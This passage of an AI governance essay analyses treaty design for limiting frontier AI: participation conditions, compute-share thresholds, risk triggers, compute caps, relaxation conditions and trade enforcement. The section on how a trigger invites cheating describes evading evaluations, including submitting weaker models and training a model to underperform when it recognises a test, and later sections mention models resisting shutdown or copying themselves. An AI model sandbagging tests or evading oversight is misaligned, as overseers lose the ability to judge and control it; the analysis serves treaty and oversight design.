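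Conditional offers help because they make it safe to move first. When three of the five players are contributing, the two outsiders get 28 each. Each outsider can offer, at no risk, to join if everyone else does, and if both make that offer, all five players get 30. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proves that players who keep to risk-free offers of this kind will settle only on outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. But one such outcome is four contributors and one free rider, who gets 34 and so has no reason to join. A climate agreement could still work if the free rider were small, but an AI treaty could not if the free rider were the United States or China.

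A different experiment let players set the membership requirement themselves. According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), the requirement was highly effective when the best result needed everyone to take part. When it needed only some of the players, they often deliberately blocked agreements that would have made them money. The paper suggests they may have objected to others benefiting without contributing. Governments could likewise block an AI treaty that left out a powerful country, even if the treaty would have made them safer.

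Requiring everyone to agree does not always help either. Reischmann cites a 1988 experiment by Banks and others in which requiring everyone to approve the outcome seemed to lower overall contributions. In Reischmann's own experiment, the computer collected whatever players had promised, so nobody could join and then cheat. His results therefore bear on getting countries to join a treaty, but not on whether they would comply afterwards.

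### Letting obligations rise in steps

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the idea to offers of different sizes. A player can promise a certain amount on condition that the group gives a certain total. A treaty could copy this by making its duties heavier as membership grows.

The parties to a staged treaty might have to register their AI chips and admit inspectors from the start. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP might apply once both the United States and China had joined, and a lower one once the parties held 95 per cent of the world's computing capacity. A country that held out for concessions could then delay only the next step, and the inspectors would gain experience in the meantime. The early steps must be safe for the countries that take them even if no further step follows. Registration is probably safe in this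 sense if the records stay confidential, but a ceiling that bound only the United States would not be.

### A threshold measured in computing capacity

Computing capacity is the obvious thing to measure if drafters want a share. The figures of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China go back to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled a dataset of large AI computing systems. If the European Union has 5 per cent and all other countries together have another 5, the choice of threshold has these effects:

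- At 55 per cent, Kyoto's figure, the United States could meet the threshold alone.
- Between 75 and 85 per cent, the United States would need partners, but the treaty could still start without China.
- Above 85 and up to 90 per cent, both powers must ratify, and the two of them are enough.
- Above 90 per cent, they also need some of the other countries. Above 95 per cent, the European Union has a veto as well.

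Everyone but China holds 85 per cent, so only a threshold above that figure makes both powers indispensable, which also gives each of them a veto. The useful range is five percentage points wide, and it shifts or disappears under other measurements. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve note, puts the American share at 74 per cent and the Chinese share at 14. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates from customs records in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

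| Shares in per cent | United States | China | All others | Total without China | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 75 | 15 | 10 | 85 | 90 |
| Haag | 74 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 88 |
| Epoch AI | 72 | 10 | 18 | 90 | 82 |

A threshold of 88 per cent makes the United States and China both necessary and sufficient in the first two rows. In the third it does neither, because the United States and its partners could meet it without China, while the two powers together could not. A threshold can make the pair both necessary and sufficient only while China has more capacity than all the other countries outside the United States combined. That may not last, since the projects that Epoch AI listed as likely in 2025 include a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a 3-gigawatt cluster in South Korea and 1-gigawatt sites in France and India.

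The data are also too weak to base a legal clause on. Haag warns that his figures come from a sample covering 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and that Chinese numbers are unreliable. Epoch AI's median estimate has smugglers bringing the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the country where it stands or the country whose company owns it. Either answer is defensible for the Abu Dhabi campus, which belongs to a project run by an Emirati firm with American partners.

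Kyoto's negotiators avoided such quarrels by fixing the shares in a table. An AI treaty could do the same, but a clause requiring 88 per cent of the shares in a fixed table would be a roundabout way of naming the United States and China, and it would be clearer to name them directly.

Requiring both the United States and China to join before the treaty takes effect is less risky than the history of the nuclear test ban might suggest. If neither would accept limits without the other, each can already prevent an effective treaty by staying out, so naming them does not add to that power. Each could still demand concessions for joining. China, for example, might ask for relief from American export controls on chips. But a country gains a new power to obstruct only if the others would have gone ahead without it, as most of the world would have done with a test ban that lacked North Korea. Drafters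 should therefore name a country only if its absence would make the others refuse to be bound.

### The countries behind the two leaders

A treaty between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They call the two powers essential and would put them on an executive council that could later admit others, including countries with special leverage over AI development.

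Several of those countries have very little computing capacity of their own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. South Korean companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new factories take years to build. Losing access to these suppliers could severely limit an outsider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

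A threshold based on computing capacity would hardly register these countries, so drafters might be tempted to name them too. But every name is another chance of failure. If each named country has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, two will both ratify 90 per cent of the time, six will all do so 74 per cent of the time, and 44 only 10 per cent of the time. (Real decisions are not independent. Pakistan watches India, and Russia followed the United States.)

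China does not accept that Taiwan is a state and would not sign a treaty that listed it as one. Negotiators have worked around this by giving Taiwan other labels. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and takes part in some fisheries agreements as a "fishing entity". An AI treaty could admit it as a chip-producing economy, but requiring Taiwan to join before the treaty takes effect would add a dispute over its status to an already difficult negotiation.

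The chip suppliers matter most after the treaty has started, because they can slow down a country that stays outside but cannot take back the chips it already has. The treaty could therefore start with the United States and China, and its stricter limits could wait until, say, three of the four suppliers had promised not to sell to outsiders. China might still want American allies to join early, because US companies could otherwise move their training to Japan or South Korea. Drafters could deal with that more directly by making each party answerable for its companies' training wherever it takes place.

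### The wait before entry into force

Delay is more dangerous with AI than it was with emissions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the training compute of the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010. At that rate, compute would double during the test ban's 180-day interval, grow seventeenfold during a two-year ratification process, and grow almost twenty-thousandfold in the seven years Kyoto took to enter into force. A compute threshold that looked strict at signing could be far below common practice by the time it took effect, and developers would have a strong reason to hurry before then.

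Article 18 of the Vienna Convention gives some protection. A country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. A country that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait becomes unduly long. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

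A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect is vague and easy to end. In 2002 the United States told the United Nations in a short letter that it would not join the International Criminal Court and no longer had any obligations as a signatory. It is also unclear which AI projects would defeat a treaty's purpose. A signatory could train a model just above the future limit, argue that the limit did not apply yet, and still have the model to use after the treaty took effect. Drafters can remove this doubt by banning training above the limit from a stated date soon after signature, and by applying the treaty's controls to any model trained after that date.

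Countries can make such a standstill legally binding before ratification by applying the treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows them to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if they agree to do so. This can last for decades, as it did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. In 2013 Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally during the month before it formally became a party, so its duties began at once.

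For AI, chip registration and a temporary standstill would be the natural parts to apply provisionally. They need their own participation condition, though, because otherwise a country could be applying the standstill while its rival had not even signed, which is the kind of situation the main condition was meant to prevent. Provisional application could begin once both the United States and China had signed. It suits a wait of months better than one of years, because most treaties let a country end it by giving notice that it will not become a party, and an American president who imposed the standstill before the Senate had voted would probably face a challenge in court.

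Simultaneous ratification could keep the wait short. A participation condition protects the first country to ratify from being bound alone, but the last country still has extra bargaining power, as Russia showed. Two countries can remove that advantage by exchanging their ratifications at the same moment. The US and Russian foreign ministers did so in Munich in February 2011, bringing the New START nuclear arms treaty into force.

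The United States and China did something similar in September 2016, when Presidents Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris climate agreement together in Hangzhou. To enter into force, the agreement needed 55 countries with 55 per cent of global emissions, and the two brought about 38 per cent. It entered into force two months later, less than a year after its adoption. Obama could join without asking the Senate partly because the agreement set no binding emission targets. A treaty with binding limits on training would probably need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so the president would have to win that vote first and then hold back the ratification until China was ready to deposit its own.

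## Deciding when the limits start, what they forbid and when they end

The treaty can take effect once the United States and China have both ratified it, but the drafters still have to decide what it forbids on its first day. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposal would let countries go on training models until a test of danger, called a risk trigger, brings the limits into effect. The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would impose the limits at once and leave for later the decision about when it is safe to lift them.

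### From a compute threshold to a pause

Suppose a company in a country that has joined the Observatory's treaty plans a large training run. It first compares the run's compute with the treaty's threshold. Scholefield and colleagues use the threshold only as a filter, so the company may exceed it, but its model is then audited.

Testing begins during the model's training and repeats at intervals that the safety institutes approve. Public testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, deception or copying itself. They may need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and permission to train it further to find out what it could do. The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model's risks stay below a set level.

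If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the company's own government has to order a pause.

The wording is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause arises only if the institutes determine that the model does pose one, which shifts the burden to them. The wording does not cover models for which testers cannot establish either conclusion, and with today's tests that could be most advanced models.

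The pause is also narrower than the one Barten first proposed. In Time, he called for every signatory to halt all potentially unsafe training. The later paper proposes pausing only the model that failed, so an institute that judged its own country's best model unsafe would stop its training while an equally dangerous foreign model stayed in training.

### Limits from the first day

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties form a coalition whose executive council starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. The draft sorts training runs by size:

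- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer hands over its code and data in advance and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the technical body can pause it if the model behaves worryingly.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

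Another ceiling, of 10²³ FLOP, covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them, so a recall would not work.

Scher and his co-authors would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the compute limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute and the algorithms of 2025 to be safe, and because it leaves some margin if the algorithms improve.

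To protect that margin, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into research that may continue under supervision and research that must stop. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Medical diagnosis, climate modelling and other specific applications would remain unrestricted.

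This is the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since an algorithm can be worked out on paper. Scher and his co-authors hope enforcement is possible because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and inspectors could interview them. They cite US nuclear law as a precedent, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in a private company. But they acknowledge that US courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

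### Whether to wait

Barten's claim that sceptics could sign is plausible, because a government that doubts the danger expects never to have to pause. If it sees a 2 per cent chance that the trigger will ever be met, its expected loss from promising a pause is a fiftieth of its loss from pausing immediately. Barten wrote in Time that all the AI of late 2024 was far below the dangerous level and would be unaffected, and that many people found an immediate pause politically unpalatable.

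The argument works only if sceptics trust the testers. A government that thinks AI is safe but safety institutes are alarmist will expect a false alarm, so it will want a very high bar for starting the limits, or control over its own institute. Also, if a government promised to accept limits because it expected them never to start, its promise is weak evidence that it will comply if they do.

Scher and his co-authors give several reasons not to delay the limits. Nobody can say when dangerous capabilities will appear, so developers may reach them before the limits start. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive. A model that can do AI research might find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities.

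The limits would therefore begin when breakout is closest. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a hidden project. Their chance of finding it before breakout is 71 per cent if the project needs two years, but 26 per cent if it needs six months. In the game described earlier, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded one third, so the same inspectors would deter the slow project but not the fast one. The prize would probably be larger by then too, because every government could see what the technology does.

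There are two good replies. Under the Observatory's treaty, audits and reporting begin at entry into force, so inspectors might have years of practice before any pause. A finding of danger might also frighten governments out of cheating. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion of a stricter treaty, contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owners an advantage over rivals, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its builder too.

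How far fear would help depends on what the testers find. Anyone who believes a finding that a model resists being shut down has a reason to stop, but a general who learns that a model can break into well-defended networks may want one. The Observatory's trigger covers both malicious use and loss of control, so some of its findings would make cheating more attractive.

Scher and his co-authors concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign their draft. They expect that to change once leaders understand the risk, and they sketch a gradual route to the limits, starting with joint declarations and moving on to confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. On that route, too, the limits arrive only after governments have become alarmed. Barten adds a binding promise made beforehand, and if alarm comes suddenly there may be no time to negotiate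 one.

A treaty could combine the two designs by imposing a ceiling from the first day at ten times the largest known training run, and lowering it after a finding of danger. The ceiling would stop nobody at signing. If training compute kept growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, it would start to limit the largest runs after about 20 months, whether or not any institute had reported a danger. Some sceptics would reject the treaty for that reason, but a treaty without such a ceiling depends entirely on the institutes' judgement and willingness to raise the alarm.

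### How a trigger invites cheating

A country can escape a risk trigger without breaking any limit, simply by making sure that the trigger is never met.

One way is to dispute the results. Scholefield and her co-authors report that small changes in how testers word their prompts can change a model's score significantly. They also cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. A government could therefore contest almost any finding. Righetti suggests tests that would be harder to dispute, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. But such a trial takes time, and the model's developer could continue training in the meantime.

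Developers can also keep their best models away from testers. They might submit a weaker version, train a model to underperform when it recognises a test, or stop the main training run just below the threshold and improve the model by other means. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should count only the main training run or also later training and the compute a model uses when it runs. Developers can use whatever the rule leaves out to get around it. Repeated tests during training help, and so does giving testers access to the weights, because they can then train the model further to bring out abilities it has not shown.

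The institutes are part of their governments. The most revealing tests require security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Other parties would then have to accept its results, with the United States relying on a Chinese institute's tests of the most advanced Chinese model, and vice versa.

### Who decides

A joint body would remove that dependence, but each side would see more of the other's technology. The body would also need a voting rule for pauses. If every member had to agree, the country whose model was in question could block a pause, but if any member could impose one alone, a country could stop a rival's best project whenever it liked.

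The Institute's draft largely avoids this problem by forbidding any run above 10²² FLOP unless both American and Chinese inspectors approve it. But the vetoes cause a problem when the limits need tightening. If better algorithms make the thresholds too generous, the head of the technical body can lower them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either country can refuse. Scher and his co-authors present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but it makes them just as hard to tighten for more than 30 days.

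If a fixed measurement determines when the limits start, no vote is needed. Inspectors can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, and the result leaves little to argue about, but compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. A fixed test of capability would measure the danger more directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees promise in that approach but notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand developers' efforts to get round them.

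The drafters could use compute to decide which models need testing and a joint panel to judge the results. To keep the accused country from blocking the panel, they could let any two institutes impose a pause of, say, 60 days, with a majority vote needed to extend it. A false alarm would then delay development by about two months.

### A risk limit of 0.002 per cent a year

No test available in 2026 can show that a system's risk of escaping human control is below 0.002 per cent a year, the limit Barten suggested for general systems.

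If a system with a constant failure rate runs for n years without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n a year. To show in this way that the rate of losing control is below 0.002 per cent a year, testers would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control. Running thousands of copies at once would not solve the problem, because the copies would share the same flaws, and good behaviour in a test may not carry over to situations where the system has real power.

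Nuclear engineers cannot wait that long either, so they calculate the risk of an accident from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody can do this for a large AI model, because nobody knows which internal faults would lead to a loss of control or how often they occur. Finke describes research that might eventually help, such as work on mathematical proofs that a model meets safety requirements, or on a complete list of the concepts a model uses to produce its outputs. But many developers treat proofs as out of reach, and researchers have not agreed on what a complete list would have to contain.

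Actual tests show much less. Finke describes one in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

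The limit is also flawed because it applies to each model separately, and better tests would not fix this. If the risks were independent, a hundred models that each carried a risk of 0.002 per cent a year would together carry a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over fifty years. A treaty should therefore limit the total risk. Nobody can measure that, so its trigger would have to be an event that testers can observe, such as a model copying itself to an outside server and resisting removal.

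### Compute thresholds and why they go out of date

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would require states to regulate models above one compute threshold and forbid them to develop any above a second, higher one. Scholefield and her co-authors put the lowest figure in the draft at 10²¹ FLOP and collect others from a treaty by Tolga Bilge, a paper by Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. The table compares these figures with the compute developers used for several well-known models.

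| Training compute (FLOP) | What would start at this level | Model that took about this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation (Miotti and Wasil) | |
| 10²² | Monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | |
| 10²³ | International laboratory only (Bilge) | |
| 3 × 10²³ | | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10²⁴ | Regulation (Trager and colleagues); ban (Scher and colleagues) | |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
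| 5 × 10²⁴ | | gpt-oss-120B (2025) |
| 10²⁵ | Regulation (PauseAI) | |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban (Bilge) | |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |

The figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 come from their developers, OpenAI and Meta, and the other three come from Scher et al. Companies seldom publish how much compute their most advanced models used, so the table omits the largest systems of 2026. Even so, a model from 2024 exceeds every threshold, and GPT-3, which could barely hold a conversation, exceeds the lowest by a factor of 300.

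Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years. In a little over four years it would take less than 10²², too little for even the Institute's monitoring to cover. To keep the limit at the same level of capability, the parties would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year.

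Miotti and Wasil propose annual review meetings, but the threshold would be three times too high by the time of each meeting. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and her co-authors, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20 per cent. But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

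The threshold also cannot fall forever. The Institute's draft leaves groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. At the estimated rate, one such chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and his co-authors restrict research mainly for this reason. The Observatory's treaty contains no such restriction, so a pause under it would get easier to break every year. After four years, a cheat would need only about an eightieth of the compute needed at the start.

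### Conditions for relaxing or ending the limits

Finke considers how the parties might lift a ceiling on training compute. He assumes that the parties are China and the members of NATO, that other countries have some ability to catch up, and that a damaged reputation is the main penalty for cheating. He expects the ceiling to rise in steps, each after the parties meet what he calls a relaxation condition.

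Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end the limits. None of the arms control and environmental agreements he surveys includes criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose, and most deal instead with a country that wants to leave early. He grades seven possible criteria by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how well they have worked before.

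| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits stay unless all agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a country withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
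| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body works out later | – | – | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness means better safety research and a society better able to absorb shocks such as mass unemployment or AI-assisted cyberattacks. It scores highest on accuracy, which Finke thinks governments would value most, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether development had become safe, but the experts might weigh the dangers differently from the governments, which might not want to be bound by their answer. A list of specific research problems would leave less to judgement, but companies would have a strong reason to meet its terms without serving its purpose.

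The grades for the absence of incidents look generous. Finke himself says that it is often unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident, and that someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause one on purpose. A period without incidents under a ceiling is also weak evidence of what more powerful models would do without the ceiling.

He recommends a five-year ceiling. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

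An expiry date makes signing easier, but it weakens the treaty towards the end. Developers can prepare for a race they know is coming, as Finke acknowledges. The threat of resuming the race also deters less when the race is about to resume anyway. In the earlier game, complying was worth 3 and racing 1. If a government near the end of the five years valued the rest of the treaty at only 1.1, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from one third to 97 per cent. Because an extension requires agreement, any government that wanted to race could refuse every proposal and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke suggests that consent from a chosen group of countries might be enough, but that would not help if the government refusing belonged to the group.

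The Institute's draft has the opposite default. It has no end date and would lift the limits only after conditions were met, such as years of proven success in making AI systems safe and broad expert agreement that the methods work. Either the United States or China could keep the ceiling in place by refusing to raise it. A government that expected to change its mind about the danger would find it hard to sign a treaty on these terms.

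Finke points out that a fixed ceiling does not stop progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after five years an unchanged ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The limit would in effect have loosened 243-fold, even if the parties had met none of the conditions for relaxing it.

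## Reducing the commercial gain from cheating

Limiting training also limits what companies can sell. Treaties bind governments, but private companies train most frontier models, so the commercial temptation to cheat comes through them. Companies lobby for loopholes while governments negotiate. Once a treaty is agreed, they can move their training to a country outside it or break the national law that implements it. A government that wants to keep the jobs, investment and tax revenue may choose not to check closely whether companies comply.

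Commercial gain led to cheating under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, where foam makers had kept using the chemical because it was cheaper than the substitutes. Many small factories, a price difference and weak inspection are enough to explain this without supposing that Beijing ordered it.

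### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic also reports annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, of about $81 billion. It warns of slower growth ahead, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

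OpenAI's figures are less certain. Press reports in September 2026 put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), the Financial Times then saw documents for investors that put it close to $50 billion. An unnamed source told CNBC that the higher number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead attributes it to investors adding 70 per cent growth to an assumed $40 billion. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualised revenue differently, so the gap between the two companies' figures is not very informative.

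Spending on data centres is larger than either company's sales. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect for 2026. Most of it is for data centres, though the total also includes other spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing |
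| Anthropic, annualised revenue at 31 October | about $81 billion | Company filing; no outside verification |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue at end of September | close to $50 billion | Press report of unpublished investor documents |
| OpenAI, earlier estimate | $68–70 billion | Unnamed sources; disputed |
| Four largest spenders, capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Anthropic, purchase and lease commitments | $900.9 billion | Company filing |

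The commitments in the last row may matter most to a treaty. About $70.7 billion of them is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and some of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. If a treaty cut Anthropic's sales by 13 per cent from October's rate, its revenue would not cover that year's payments even if it paid nobody else. Much of the money goes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Google and Amazon are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so they would have their own reasons to lobby against strict limits.

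Shareholders also care about future sales. In October some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to a Reuters report (again from unnamed sources) in The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). That is more than 18 times its annualised revenue. A treaty that left every current product on sale could still eliminate much of that value.

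### The same licence in every country

Under equal licensing rules, every party would forbid companies to train models above the treaty's threshold without a licence, and would grant licences on the same terms. Cloud companies would refuse to serve unlicensed developers. These rules would deter cheating by companies that would accept limits if their competitors did. The Straits Times reports one case of such competitive pressure, in which Anthropic released a new model to keep pace with OpenAI after its own chief executive had called for slower releases.

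Penalties have to keep up with the industry's growth. The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic in 2026, the cap would be about $138 million, less than its daily revenue at October's rate. The threat of losing its licence would worry the company far more.

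Licensing takes companies time and makes them give up some secrecy, and it requires governments to have a competent regulator. It does little about a government that wants its own companies to win, because that government can grant them licences generously, so somebody has to check the regulators.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which would make it harder for foreign inspectors to steal trade secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

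Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other specialised inputs. The models for this are the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for money-laundering controls.

After a notice period, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments normally free-ride on sanctions, since each would like the others to bear the cost of lost trade. Under this rule, a government that quietly went on trading would risk being cut off too. Trager and his co-authors say this reverses the usual problem, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

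The scheme should work well on a middle-sized country that hopes to attract developers fleeing the treaty, because such a country needs foreign chips for its data centres and foreign customers for its products. It should work less well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If the United States failed to meet the standards, the other countries would have to cut themselves off from the country with most of the world's AI computing capacity, and they probably wouldn't. China already faces American controls on advanced chips, so a chip ban would take less from it than from a country that can now buy freely. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a company working under a military contract could fall outside it.

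Countries that apply the restrictions lose chip sales and can no longer import some goods. Scholefield and colleagues are still optimistic about using trade. They cite a review by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. Selection may explain part of this finding, since governments are more willing to accept enforcement of rules they already meant to follow.

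### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best precedent for this kind of pressure, because countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers in the countries that joined. It could take effect only once at least 11 countries, with at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. They did so in less than sixteen months. Parties then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop exporting to them. They also banned imports from non-parties of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

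Poorer countries that used very little of the chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay their additional costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The five-country game described earlier helps explain why the participation condition and the trade bans belonged together. In that game a country is 4 points better off staying out, whatever the others do. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, which takes 1.25 points from each outsider, and ignore any loss to the members themselves. Three members can take away 3.75 points, not quite enough to bring anyone in. Four can take away 5 points, so the fifth country joins, and after that nobody gains by leaving. A participation condition of four members would keep the treaty from starting while its trade restrictions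 were still too weak.

### Tariffs on everything

Members of a climate club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from countries that stay out (IIASA, *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties*, 2014). *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) found that without such penalties, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. It also found that small penalties can hold together a large coalition that cuts emissions deeply.

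Nordhaus's climate club model covers 15 regions and tests carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 per cent. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent produced full or nearly full participation. At $100, even the highest tariff could not secure broad participation. The more countries must give up under a treaty, the heavier the penalty for staying out has to be, and a halt to frontier AI would require them to give up a great deal.

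Iverson (2024) extends the model to a club with two tiers. Countries in the lower tier must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the upper tier's average or face tariffs. The stable upper tier contains only the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement achieves a third of the emission cuts that would be best for the world. Cuts of that size would still help the climate, but the United States would probably not take part in an AI treaty that put China in a tier with looser limits.

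### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chemical companies could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals with others that kept food just as cold in a refrigerator, and some of the largest companies expected to profit from selling the replacements. Frontier AI models are harder to replace. Narrow systems can do some of the same tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but for most purposes the only substitute for a more capable general model is a less capable one.

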